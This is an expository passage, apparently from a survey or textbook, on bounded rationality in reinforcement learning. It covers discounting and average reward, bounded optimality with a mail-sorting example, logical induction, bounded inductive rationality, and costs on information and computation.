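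However, common algorithms such as Q-learning don't maximise this average, and the discount factor γ does matter for them. Naik and colleagues give an example with one decision, where going left earns 1 immediately and going right earns 2 after a delay. Suppose the agent returns to the start after five steps either way, and the reward for going right comes on the fifth step. Going right earns twice the average reward, but an agent that maximises discounted value prefers it only if γ is above about 0.84.

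Raising γ towards 1 may not solve this problem. When all policies are available, Blackwell's theorem ensures that some policy is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. But Naik and colleagues point out that nobody knows beforehand how close γ must be, and that most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1. With a restricted policy class, such a policy may not exist. For an agent that starts in room A, the best probability of action 1 is $(1+\gamma)/(4\gamma)$ whenever γ is above one third. This probability keeps falling towards one half as γ approaches 1, so no single policy is best for every γ close enough to 1.

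Economists have begun to use the argument. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trains simulated firms to maximise average profit, partly because he accepts that discounted profit is ill-defined for algorithms that use approximations. His other reason is practical. If a firm can change its price every half hour and discounts by 0.99 each time, profits a year away get a weight of only about 10⁻⁷⁷. He still applies a discount factor of 0.95 when he checks whether a firm would gain by undercutting its rival once, though he admits that this is not entirely fair to algorithms trained on a different objective. An average over an endless run would give a single price cut no weight.

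### Choosing where the agent starts

The simplest reply to Naik and colleagues is to say how likely the agent is to start in each state. A policy's score is then the average of its values over the possible starting states, and any two policies can be compared. Mambelli, Bongers and colleagues (2024), in *When Do Off-Policy and On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Align?*, treat this as the standard objective, since it describes what a policy earns once someone puts it to use. If the agent starts in room A with probability $w$, its best probability of action 1 is

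$$p = \frac{3.4 + 0.4w}{7.2}$$

This rises from 0.472 when the agent always starts in B to 0.528 when it always starts in A. A single best policy exists for each $w$, but $w$ must be specified first.

Many algorithms learn from data that another policy collected and weight the states by how often that policy visited them. Mambelli and colleagues point out that this weighting doesn't change the optimal policy if the agent can represent all policies, but that it can change the best policy in a restricted class. They prove that the two objectives converge as γ approaches 1, provided the agent can eventually get from any state to any other and does not move through the states in a fixed cycle. The same happens in the rooms example, where an agent that starts in A should take action 1 with probability 0.75 if γ is 0.5, but 0.503 if γ is 0.99.

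Naik and colleagues reject the starting distribution because it gives too much importance to the beginning of a long life. An agent that runs a warehouse for years may never return to the stock levels of its first day. In *Classical Policy Gradient*, Thomas, Jordan and colleagues (2019) add that the objective based on this distribution violates Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires an optimal policy to remain optimal in whatever state its first decisions lead to. An agent that starts in A and follows the best policy for A will soon be in B, where a different policy would do better. They also note that most algorithms presented as maximising this objective leave out one of its discounting terms, because they perform poorly with it. They propose an objective that weights states by how often the agent visits them during a run, but admit that maximising it sometimes leads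 to unreasonable behaviour.

These objections are reasons to prefer one set of weights to another. They don't show that discounted learning has no objective once someone has chosen the weights, so the title of Naik and colleagues' paper seems too strong. Average reward also involves a choice, since it ignores the rewards in any finite period. A policy that loses a million points in a disaster at the start has the same average reward as one that avoids the disaster, as long as both earn the same afterwards.

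It also depends on the agent being able to move between the two rooms. Suppose a wall separates them, so that the agent always stays in the room where it starts. Always taking action 1 then averages +1 per step in A and −1 in B, and always taking action 2 gives the reverse. Average reward now also gives only a partial ordering of these policies, so the designer must again decide how likely each start is. Both Naik and colleagues and Singh and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that an agent's long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it began.

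The weights are therefore part of the designer's objective. With a complete policy class, the designer could leave them unstated, because the same policy would be best whatever the weights. Agnostic learning, which looks for the best predictor when none in the class is right, is simpler than choosing a policy in one respect, because a predictor usually doesn't affect which cases it will face, while a policy does.

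### The theory of the second best

When an agent can't reach the optimal policy, imitating it in every way it can may not be the best alternative. Economists have a long-standing argument for a similar point, which Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, traces to a 1956 article by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. In their theory, an ideal economy has to meet several conditions at once. If one of them can't be met, meeting the others may no longer be desirable and can even make things worse. A textbook example is a monopoly that pollutes. Breaking it up removes one departure from the ideal, but if nobody can tax or limit the pollution, more competition may increase output and cause more harm.

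The ideal agent in the two rooms knows which room it is in, never acts at random, and earns 10. An agent that doesn't know which room it is in earns −8 or −10 if it never acts at random, and 0 if it tosses a coin. Matching the ideal agent in one respect can therefore be worse than matching it in neither. The same is true of individual actions. The optimal policy searches when the robot's charge is high, but a robot that copies this without a gauge has to search when its charge is low too, and does worse than if it always waited. Similarly, an ideal agent should pursue exactly what its designer wants, but Sorg and colleagues' foraging bird may do better with an extra reward.

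The theory doesn't imply that resembling the ideal always does harm. The effect of any one change depends on its context, according to Lipsey (2012) in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*. This makes the theory hard to apply, and *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* dismisses it as useful for blackboard demonstrations but not for real public issues. The two-room example is also a simplified demonstration. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that agents without memory can do fairly well in many problems where they see only part of the state.

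Economists also disagree about what to do when even the second best is out of reach. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that, under quite general conditions, policymakers should then meet whichever of the ideal's requirements they can. Lipsey disagrees, and in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (2007) he also criticised general rules for piecemeal improvement. Designers of limited agents are often in the position Ng describes. Michael Littman proved that finding the best policy that uses no memory is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly for all large problems. Designers can at least compare a short list of candidates. Singh and colleagues point out that, if average reward is the objective, enough trial runs will identify the best of any finite set of policies with as much confidence as one likes.

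## Choosing the best program the machine can run

The owner of the robot without a battery gauge could score each of the robot's few policies and keep the best one. Bounded optimality extends this method to every program that a given machine can run, and the target is the program with the highest score. A program's score reflects the time it spends computing and the mistakes it makes when it decides quickly.

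### From satisficing to bounded optimality

Herbert Simon started the study of bounded rationality in the 1940s and 1950s by pointing out that people and firms have limited time and ability to deliberate. He proposed satisficing, in which an agent sets an aspiration level, searches until it finds an option that meets it, and stops. For example, a couple selling their house might take the first offer above £300,000. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) argue that Simon's work helps describe how people and firms behave but gives designers no general method. A designer can sometimes calculate the best aspiration level, but the rest of the design stays fixed.

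In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished two kinds of rationality. A "type I" agent maximises expected utility, while a "type II" agent also takes into account the time and other resources that deliberation uses. A type II chess player with one minute for a move would examine exactly the lines of play that lead to the best choice in that time. But working out which lines those are also takes time, and Russell and Subramanian point out that this is often harder than choosing the move.

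In 1987, Eric Horvitz used the term "bounded optimality" for the best use of computation, given the problems an agent can expect and the limits on its resources. Russell and Subramanian made the idea precise by optimising the agent's program instead of the deliberation behind a single decision.

### What a machine can do in time

An agent function is a purely mathematical object that gives the agent's action for every possible history of percepts. An agent program is the code that produces the actions on an actual machine, M. In each time step, M takes in the latest percept, carries out a finite number of instructions, updates its memory and outputs an action. If the program hasn't reached a decision yet, the action may be to do nothing.

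Every program $l$ running on M therefore produces some agent function, written $\text{Agent}(l, M)$. The functions that M can produce make up its feasible set:

$$\text{Feasible}(M) = \{\, f \mid f = \text{Agent}(l, M) \text{ for some } l \in \mathcal{L}_M \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the finite set of programs that M can run. These programs implement far fewer functions than are computable. Perfect chess, for example, is computable but not feasible within tournament time limits.

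Perfect rationality requires the best of all agent functions, feasible or not. A bounded-optimal agent needs only the highest-scoring program for its machine:

$$l_{opt} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

$\mathbf{E}$ is a set of possible environments with a probability for each, and $V$ is a program's expected score over them. A computer with eight megabytes of memory has 2²⁶ bits, so it can hold at most $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. Because this number is finite, at least one program has the highest score. The conflict between the two identical-looking rooms cannot arise, because the designer has specified where each environment starts and how likely it is.

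### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the definition with a machine that reads the zip codes on letters, which arrive at irregular intervals, and sorts them into bins. The designer has several neural networks that can read a zip code, and the slower ones are more accurate. A program is a list of networks that the machine runs one after another on the same letter. When the next letter arrives, the machine uses the answer from the most accurate network that has finished. If none has finished, it rejects the letter.

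If the designer knows how long the machine has for each letter, the best program is simply the most accurate network that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second costs a fixed amount $c$, the best program is the single network with the highest accuracy minus $c$ times its running time. Longer lists become useful when the deadline is uncertain. The value of a list $s$ of $m$ networks is then

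$$V(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Pr(\text{deadline comes after network } i \text{ finishes, before } i+1 \text{ does}) \times Q_i$$

where $Q_i$ is the accuracy of the best network that has finished by then. For the last network, any time after it finishes counts.

Suppose a quick network takes 1 second and is right 60 per cent of the time, a slow one takes 3 seconds and is right 90 per cent of the time, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 seconds.

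| Program | Letter rejected | Quick answer used | Slow answer used | Letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quick only | 10% | 90% | – | 54% |
| slow only | 30% | – | 70% | 63% |
| slow, then quick | 30% | 0% | 70% | 63% |
| quick, then slow | 10% | 30% | 60% | 72% |

Running the quick network first delays the slow one by a second, which loses 9 percentage points, but it provides an answer during the three seconds the slow one takes to run, which gains 18. With a deadline like this one, a quick network is worth running first if it gives more accuracy per second than the slow one. Russell and Subramanian's small example has three procedures with accuracies of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. All three give the same accuracy per second, so running a quick one first makes no difference.

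At least one best list runs the networks in order of increasing accuracy, because a less accurate network that runs after a better one uses time and never changes the answer. With 40 networks, this leaves 2⁴⁰ lists, or about a trillion. Russell and Subramanian avoid checking them all by building the best list from shorter best lists. For networks that take from 1 to 40 seconds, this takes on the order of a million steps.

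They simulated such a sorter with randomly timed letters. It worked best at about six letters a minute, where the optimal list scored about 7 per cent higher than the best single network, with no extra hardware. The advantage grew as the arrival times became more variable. However, the proof of optimality covers only fixed lists of the given networks. A program that first checked whether the handwriting was neat and then chose a suitable network might do better.

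### Allowing for a faster machine

Saving a single instruction can change which program is best, so exact results about bounded optimality tend to be fragile. Computer scientists have a similar problem when they compare algorithms, and they deal with it by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian adapt this to agents. A program $l$ is *asymptotically bounded optimal* if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that

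$$V^*(l, kM, n) \ge V^*(l', M, n) \quad \text{for every program } l' \text{ and every } n > n_0$$

$V^*$ is the program's worst score in any environment of complexity $n$, and $kM$ is the same machine made $k$ times faster. The program may be worse than other programs on equal hardware, but on the faster machine it must score at least as well as any other program does on the original. Giving the program $k$ times longer to run wouldn't be equivalent, because letters would keep arriving during the extra time. Another version gives the machine $k$ times more memory.

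The weaker standard can be met even when the designer knows nothing about the deadline. The designer takes the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4, 8 and so on, and the machine runs them in turn until the deadline comes. Suppose it comes after $t$ seconds. The first time limit that is at least $t$ is less than $2t$, and the limits up to and including it add up to less than $4t$. A machine four times faster therefore finishes all these programs before the deadline, and the last of them is at least as good as anything the original machine could have finished by then.

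With the three procedures above, the combined program first does nothing, then runs the 2-second procedure twice and the 7-second one once. On the faster machine, its answer reaches quality 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any time within 10 seconds, one of the best programs for the original machine runs the first two procedures in turn. Its answer reaches quality 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7, so the combined program's answer is never worse.

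If the components are themselves only asymptotically optimal, their constants multiply the factor of four. The definition also sets no limit on $k$, so a program that needs a machine a million times faster would qualify. The combined program also needs a rule for when to stop. It can stop when the next letter arrives, but if the only time pressure is a penalty for each second, the designer has to supply an aspiration level like Simon's.

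### Judging programs instead of actions

An optimal policy in an ordinary MDP takes the best action in every state, so we can check it one action at a time. A forum post called *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality* argues that this no longer works once the amount of computing an agent does matters. There may be no program that always finds the best action, and which action is best may depend on how much computing the agent has already done. Bounded rationality is then a property only of the whole policy.

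The post's example uses a function that scrambles a string of digits and is extremely hard to reverse. The agent sees a scrambled string and must guess how many times the digit "e" appears in the original, which has 128 random digits, each with sixteen possible values. A program that can't reverse the function should guess 8. (The post gives 32, apparently because it counts bits instead of digits.) In the post's case the true number is 10, so 10 would have been the better answer there, but a program could reliably give it only by reversing the function or by having this particular string in its memory. There are 2⁵¹² possible strings, so storing the answers for a few of them would use up memory and hardly improve the average. A commenter objects that the function in the post, SHA-3, can turn several originals into the same string, but the example would also work with a scrambling function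 that doesn't do this.

The mail sorter shows this on a smaller scale. Suppose the next letter comes after 3.5 seconds. The program that runs only the slow network has finished by then, while the program that runs the quick network first needs another half a second and must use the quick network's less accurate answer. The slow-only program does better on this letter, but the other program sorts 72 per cent of all letters correctly instead of 63. The designer couldn't fix this case separately, because running the slow network first would make the answers to other letters worse. The robot without a gauge had the same difficulty.

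Choosing among programs can also change the results of game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma with a known, fixed number of rounds, two players with unlimited reasoning always betray each other, because each can reason backwards from the last round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are simple machines with limited memory. If neither machine has too many internal states relative to the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they cooperate in almost every round.

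### Who finds the best program?

Finding the best program for a task is usually much harder than doing the task. Russell and Subramanian, for example, say they cannot yet name the best chess program for an eight-megabyte computer. This could lead to an infinite regress. If an agent should use the best method for choosing its actions, it must first choose that method, presumably by the best method for doing so, and so on.

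This difficulty arises in practice in automated machine learning, where a program searches for the best way to learn from a given dataset. The program usually has to train each candidate to test it, so a badly organised search can run out of time before finding a good one. Hüllermeier and colleagues point out that deciding how to use limited resources is itself a decision problem, and the agent uses up some of those resources in solving it.

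The reply is that a bounded-optimal agent only has to run its program, not find it or know that it is the best. The mail sorter doesn't compute how long to spend on each letter, because its designer worked out the list once, beforehand, for all the letters. A program may include some reasoning about how to reason where the benefit justifies the extra computation, and a fixed rule can end that process. Auto-sklearn, a tool that Hüllermeier and colleagues describe, simply starts with the methods that did well on earlier data sets.

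This reply frees the agent from the regress, but the designer also has limited time. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) describe it as moving the decision problem from the agent to the design of the agent, and add that boundedly optimal agents are generally hard to design. Russell and Subramanian call their standard feasible by definition, since some program always meets it. But an optimal policy also exists in every finite MDP, and the complaint was that nobody could find it or carry it out. The machine can always run a boundedly optimal program, but finding that program is still a problem. Bounded optimality therefore seems more useful for comparing finished programs than for producing them, except in small problems like the mail sorter.

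### The choice of machine and environments

Because the best program depends on the machine, a proof for one computer may be worthless for the next model. The asymptotic version removes some of this dependence. Russell and Subramanian speculate, without proof, that good designs would stay much the same over a fairly wide range of speeds, provided the machine is not so small that every small change matters or so powerful that it can compute the optimal decision.

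The best program also depends on which environments the designer considers and how likely each one is. In Russell and Subramanian's model each environment is deterministic, so if the designer considers only one, some fixed sequence of actions scores as well as any program, and the agent can ignore its percepts. Observation helps only if there are several possible environments. A letter sorter that is provably optimal for the arrival times of an ordinary week may do badly in December.

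This objection also applies to unlimited agents. Any standard that averages over unknown environments needs probabilities for them, and AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, shows how much can go wrong when they are chosen badly. Using the worst score, as in the definition of asymptotic bounded optimality above, avoids the need for probabilities, but a designer may then have to sacrifice performance in ordinary cases to protect against a rare one.

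### Competing with a limited class

One way to make the target easier to reach is to ask only that the agent do nearly as well as any rival in a stated class. Agnostic learning is the study of this problem when nobody assumes that the class contains a perfect rule. Russell and Subramanian use it for a sorter whose designer must learn both the networks and their accuracies from sample letters. If each learned network is within $\epsilon$ of the best one with its running time, and each accuracy estimate is within $\epsilon_q$ of the truth, then the resulting program satisfies

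$$V(l_{opt}) - V(l) \le \epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$$

The estimation error counts twice because it can make the best list look worse than it is and another list look better. With $\epsilon$ = 0.02 and $\epsilon_q$ = 0.01, the program loses at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04. By a standard bound, about 38,000 test letters are enough to estimate one network's accuracy to within 0.01 with 99.9 per cent confidence. The designer therefore knows in advance how much data is enough, as long as future letters resemble the samples.

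Such guarantees are harder to give for policies than for predictors. The usual assumptions are very strong. One is that whenever a policy in the class can be improved state by state, the class also contains the improved version. This implies that the class contains an optimal policy, so the problem is no longer agnostic. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Sherman, Koren and Mansour, 2025) replaces this assumption with a weaker condition called variational gradient dominance. Roughly, a policy can be much worse than the best in the class only if a small change within the class would noticeably improve it, so the learner can't get stuck far below the best.

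For a classic algorithm that mixes a little of a new policy into the old one at each step, they bound the shortfall after $K$ steps by something proportional to

$$\frac{\nu^2}{K} + \nu\varepsilon + \varepsilon_{vgd}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error in estimating the values of actions, $\nu$ is larger when the condition is weaker, and $\varepsilon_{vgd}$ is a remainder that more steps don't remove. The amount of experience required depends on the size of the policy class but not on the number of states. However, the original algorithm has to store every policy it has mixed in, which for neural networks means one more network per step. Sherman and colleagues analyse other algorithms that store at most two. Their guaranteed convergence rates are slower, and they assume that any mixture of two policies in the class is also in the class, which may be false for a network of fixed size.

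An agnostic guarantee covers estimation and optimisation error but does not reduce approximation error. In the two identical-looking rooms, it could at most guarantee a learner without memory a value close to 0.028 from room A. It would not show that one bit of memory would add nearly 10 points.

### Prices that no fast trader can exploit

Limited computation also leaves an agent uncertain about things that follow logically from what it knows. Someone who knows the definition of π may have no idea whether its 87,653rd decimal digit is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, and if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is. The person would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as they are that 1 + 1 = 2. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*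 (2020) points out that a bounded reasoner's estimates can't be expected to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) propose a weaker requirement based on betting. Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for every logical statement. A share in a statement is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A slow process of deduction proves more statements over time. Traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices, using strategies they must compute in polynomial time, so the time to compute the strategy for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

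Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. By the end of day 9 the trader has spent $4.50 and, as far as anyone has proved, might lose it all. From day 10 on, every share is certainly worth a dollar. By day 100 the trader has paid $50 for shares worth $100, and the profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day. A trader *exploits* the prices if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are bounded. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the prices. The reasoner in this example fails the criterion, and to meet it would have to move its price towards a dollar.

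Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets the criterion. A trader's orders must change continuously with the prices, so for any trader there are prices at which it has no reason to trade. The algorithm combines the traders into one large trader, adding more each day, and sets prices that leave this combined trader almost nothing to gain.

The criterion also implies that the price of each statement converges and that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. The reasoner also learns patterns before it can prove the individual cases. For example, if a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer to run on larger inputs, the price on day $n$ of "the output for input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" approaches a dollar as $n$ grows, even though running the program to check might take until long after day $n$. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price on day $n$ of "the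 $n$th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

The guarantee gives no useful estimate of when any of this happens. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it uses its resources inefficiently and has poor bounds on how fast it converges. A stricter limit on the traders' computing time would make the algorithm faster, but it would learn fewer patterns. ARCHES adds that the theory gives no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do and no effective estimate of how much computation it needs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of Garrabrant and colleagues' paper, lists among the drawbacks that the algorithm doesn't make decisions, not even about which questions to think about.

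### Testing rivals that promise more

An agent that simply maximised expected reward under these prices would need sound beliefs about the actions it isn't going to take. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, this approach fails for that kind of reason. Their own theory, bounded inductive rationality, uses only the rewards that the agent actually receives. In each round the agent chooses from a set of options, states an estimate of its reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Its rivals are rules, called hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

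- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and in those tests the total reward must fall short of the total promised by an ever larger amount.

Suppose that each round offers a choice between a fixed payment, which is 0.3 in half the rounds and 0.6 in the others, and a bet that pays 1 if some remote binary digit of π is 1 and nothing otherwise. Standard decision theory recommends calculating the digit, which doesn't help if the calculation would take too long. One hypothesis always recommends the fixed payment and promises exactly that amount. It always delivers that amount, so the agent can't keep estimating less. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits behave like coin tosses, the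 bet pays more than 0.49 on average in tests, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same argument applies to any other number below 0.5.

The agent must therefore estimate about 0.5 when the payment is 0.3 and at least 0.6 when the payment is 0.6. Since it may not overestimate, it has to earn an average of 0.55. Always taking the payment earns 0.45, and always betting earns 0.5. If nobody can predict the digits in the time available, the agent can earn 0.55 only by betting when the payment is 0.3 and taking the payment when it is 0.6, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. More generally, if a fast hypothesis can identify an option that reliably pays at least some amount, the agent's average reward will be at least that amount in the limit. This also holds when an offer's payment depends on a prediction of the agent's own choice.

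Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so one that keeps earning less than it bids runs out of money. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so that it can eventually afford another test. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any such agent must, except in trivial cases. It can therefore match every program that runs somewhat faster than it does, which leaves out some programs its machine could run.

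A hypothesis can wait an extremely long time to be tested. In the allowance scheme that Oesterheld and colleagues give as an example, the hypothesis in position $i$ receives $1/(n i^2)$ in round $n$. If the first hypothesis always bids 0.5 and delivers the reward it promises, the tenth can't outbid it until about round 3 × 10²¹, even if its advice would have earned twice as much from the start. Other schemes may be faster, but the theory puts no upper limit on the wait. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could specify how an agent can best use, for example, ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem.

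The agent is also short-sighted, because the theory covers only the reward in the current round. The can-collecting robot would wait when its charge was low, since going home to recharge earns nothing in that round. Starting from a high charge, it would get 11.82 points instead of 13.79. A designer could avoid this by making each option a whole policy and each round a whole run, but the robot would then learn from one result per run instead of one per step. A test can also break the robot permanently. Every later reward is then zero and every promise of more fails, so the broken robot still meets both conditions as long as it estimates zero.

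## Limiting or charging for information and computation

Slow thinking counts against a boundedly optimal program only when it worsens the results, for example when a letter arrives before a mail sorter has finished with the last one. Several theories in economics, psychology and machine learning instead include a penalty for thinking in the objective, or limit how much information the agent can use. The target is then the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty. This policy usually responds to fewer differences between situations than the optimal policy does.

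### A price on information

Suppose a waiter brings each regular customer a drink without asking. Eight in ten want coffee, two in ten want tea, and the right drink is worth 1 point. The optimal policy gives every customer the right drink, but the waiter then has to tell them apart, which takes attention. If attention has a price, the waiter's objective becomes

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[U(s,a)] - \lambda\, I(S;A), \qquad I(S;A) = \sum_s P(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{P(a)}$$

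Here $U(s,a)$ is the utility of action $a$ in situation $s$, $P(a)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$ overall, and λ is the penalty per unit of information. The mutual information $I(S;A)$ is zero if the agent behaves the same way in every situation, and it grows as the action depends more on the situation. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Gershman and Lai (2021) call $I(S;A)$ policy complexity in *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia*.

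To find the best policy, consider making action $a$ slightly more likely in situation $s$. Per unit of probability, this adds $U(s,a)$ to the reward and $\lambda \ln(\pi(a\mid s)/P(a))$ to the cost. (The change also alters $P(a)$, but that effect cancels out.) If the difference between reward and cost were larger for one action than for another, the agent could gain by shifting probability between them. At the best policy it must therefore be the same for every action the agent uses in that situation, which gives

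$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{P(a)\,e^{U(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b P(b)\,e^{U(s,b)/\lambda}}$$

The probability of an action is its overall frequency times a factor that grows with its utility, divided by a total that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The overall frequencies depend on the policy, so the agent has to find both together. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm does this by repeatedly updating each from the other. If λ is 0.455, the factor is 9 for the right drink and 1 for the wrong one. If the waiter starts by assuming that half of all drinks served are coffees, the formula gives a policy that serves coffee 74 per cent of the time. Using 74 per cent in the formula gives 82 per cent, and further repetitions approach 87.5 per cent. At that frequency, the weights for a coffee drinker are 0.875 × 9 = 7.875 for coffee and 0.125 for tea, and the weights for a tea drinker are 0.875 for coffee and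 0.125 × 9 = 1.125 for tea.

| Policy | Coffee drinkers who get coffee | Tea drinkers who get tea | Right drinks overall | Bits used | Points after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always coffee | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0 | 0.80 |
| always the right drink | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| equally accurate for everyone | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| best balance | 98% | 56% | 90% | 0.25 | 0.82 |

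The last two policies get the same number of drinks right, but the best balance uses less information because its mistakes lean towards the common action. It often serves coffee to tea drinkers but hardly ever serves tea to coffee drinkers. If λ rises above about 0.72, the waiter should always serve coffee.

An agent that is penalized very heavily for using information can still do better than choosing at random, although descriptions of this solution sometimes say that it chooses at random. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, simulated an agent that is penalized for letting its beliefs about three options influence its choice. It expects the options to earn −1, 0 and 1 points on average. With a low penalty it explored, with a moderate penalty it always took the third option, and with a very high penalty it chose at random.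 Always taking the third option would have been better than choosing at random, because it also uses no information and earns a point more on average. The randomness probably comes from the algorithm, which starts with equal probabilities and changes them very little per repetition when the penalty is high.

An agent may have a fixed limit on information instead of a charge for it. For any limit, there is a charge per bit that leads to the same policy, and it equals the extra reward per bit that slightly more information would bring. But the two differ when the stakes change. If the right drink becomes worth 2 points, a waiter who is charged for information should use 0.63 bits instead of 0.25 and get 99 per cent of drinks right, while a waiter limited to 0.25 bits still gets 90 per cent right. A charge seems appropriate where thinking uses up something the designer could use elsewhere, such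 as battery power. A limit makes more sense for a memory chip already in the machine, because leaving it half empty saves nothing.

### The rate-distortion function

Claude Shannon studied the same trade-off in 1959 for messages that a sender compresses with some loss, such as a picture stored in a small file. The rate-distortion function is the smallest amount of information that keeps the average error at or below a given level $D$:

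$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat x\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(x,\hat x)]\,\le\, D} I(X;\hat X)$$

Here $x$ is the original, $\hat x$ is its compressed version, and $d$ measures the error, or distortion. In the café, $x$ is the drink the customer wants, $\hat x$ is the drink the waiter brings, and $d$ is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. An error rate of 20 per cent requires no information, 10 per cent requires 0.25 bits, 5 per cent requires 0.44, 1 per cent requires 0.64, and perfect service requires 0.72.

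These are averages over many cases. No waiter can store a quarter of a bit about one customer, but a code that covers many customers together can come close to that average. The function also depends on how one measures error, and this choice can undo the benefit of accounting for the limit.

In *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, for example, Turner, Arumugam and colleagues measure error by how far the agent's action probabilities are from those of the optimal policy. Under this measure, a waiter who doesn't know what each customer wants should match the optimal policy's overall frequencies by serving coffee to a random 80 per cent of customers. That gets 68 per cent of drinks right, while always serving coffee gets 80 per cent right. As in the theory of the second best, the policy closest to the optimal one is not the best policy available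 to the agent.

Turner and colleagues do prove that a small enough error guarantees a small loss of reward. If $D(R)$ is the lowest error that an agent can achieve with $R$ bits, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

$$V^{*} - V \le \frac{\sqrt{D(R)}}{\sqrt{2}\,(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, no policy can lose more than 10 points, so the bound is informative only when $D(R)$ is below 0.02. In the simulations, an agent starts in the middle of a three-by-three grid and has to reach a goal in one of two places. When the two places are on opposite edges, one bit is nearly enough for optimal behaviour, but performance drops steeply below one bit. An agent with little capacity specialises in one goal if that goal is easier to reach or more frequent. If the goals are equally attractive, it divides its moves between them.

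### Other costs of thinking

The economist Christopher Sims introduced a limit on information into economics with his theory of rational inattention. In this theory, people respond slowly or imprecisely to prices and interest rates because they can take in only so many bits about them.

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun penalize the agent for moving away from a default policy it starts with. The solution has the same form as the one above, with the default probabilities in place of the overall frequencies $P(a)$. With a penalty weight of 0.455, a waiter whose default is to serve tea and coffee equally often would get 90 per cent of drinks right for both groups. This policy, shown in the third row of the table, is the best one if changing a habit is what takes effort.

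Both approaches measure information but not the computation needed to find the right action. A chess move takes about 12 bits to write down, enough to name the square a piece leaves and the square it moves to. So even perfect play has a policy complexity of at most about 12 bits, although no computer can work out the perfect move in every position. When computation is the main difficulty, a penalty on information accounts for little of that difficulty.

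Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths instead penalize computation. In their approach, resource rationality, people use the mental strategy that best balances the quality of its decisions against the time and effort it takes. Suppose a chess player compares two moves by imagining how the game might continue. One imagined game picks the better move 70 per cent of the time, the majority of three does so 78 per cent of the time, and the majority of five 84 per cent. If the better move is worth 10 points and each imagined game subtracts 0.3, the player should imagine three games. Resource rationality resembles bounded optimality, but psychologists mostly use it to explain what people do.

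The same idea can be built into a learning program. In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a solar panel that a computer turns towards the sun. The computer uses some of the electricity, so the designer should count only what is left for the grid. They tested a penalty for computation on 46 Atari video games with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. The standard program makes 12 decisions per second of play. The modified program could hold an action for up to eight times as long, and it lost a fixed amount of reward for each decision. At that rate, the standard program would have lost as much reward as it earned.

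The modified program made 3.6 decisions per second on average and still scored higher in 75 per cent of the games. Its largest gain was 487 per cent and its largest loss 30 per cent. But both programs trained for 40 million decisions, so the one that decided less often saw about three times as much play, which could explain its higher scores. Orenstein and colleagues reply that the games with the largest savings were not the ones where scores improved most. They also cite earlier findings that repeating actions can help a program explore. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that an agent can learn when to save computation than that charging for computation improves play.

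### What to remember about a changing quantity

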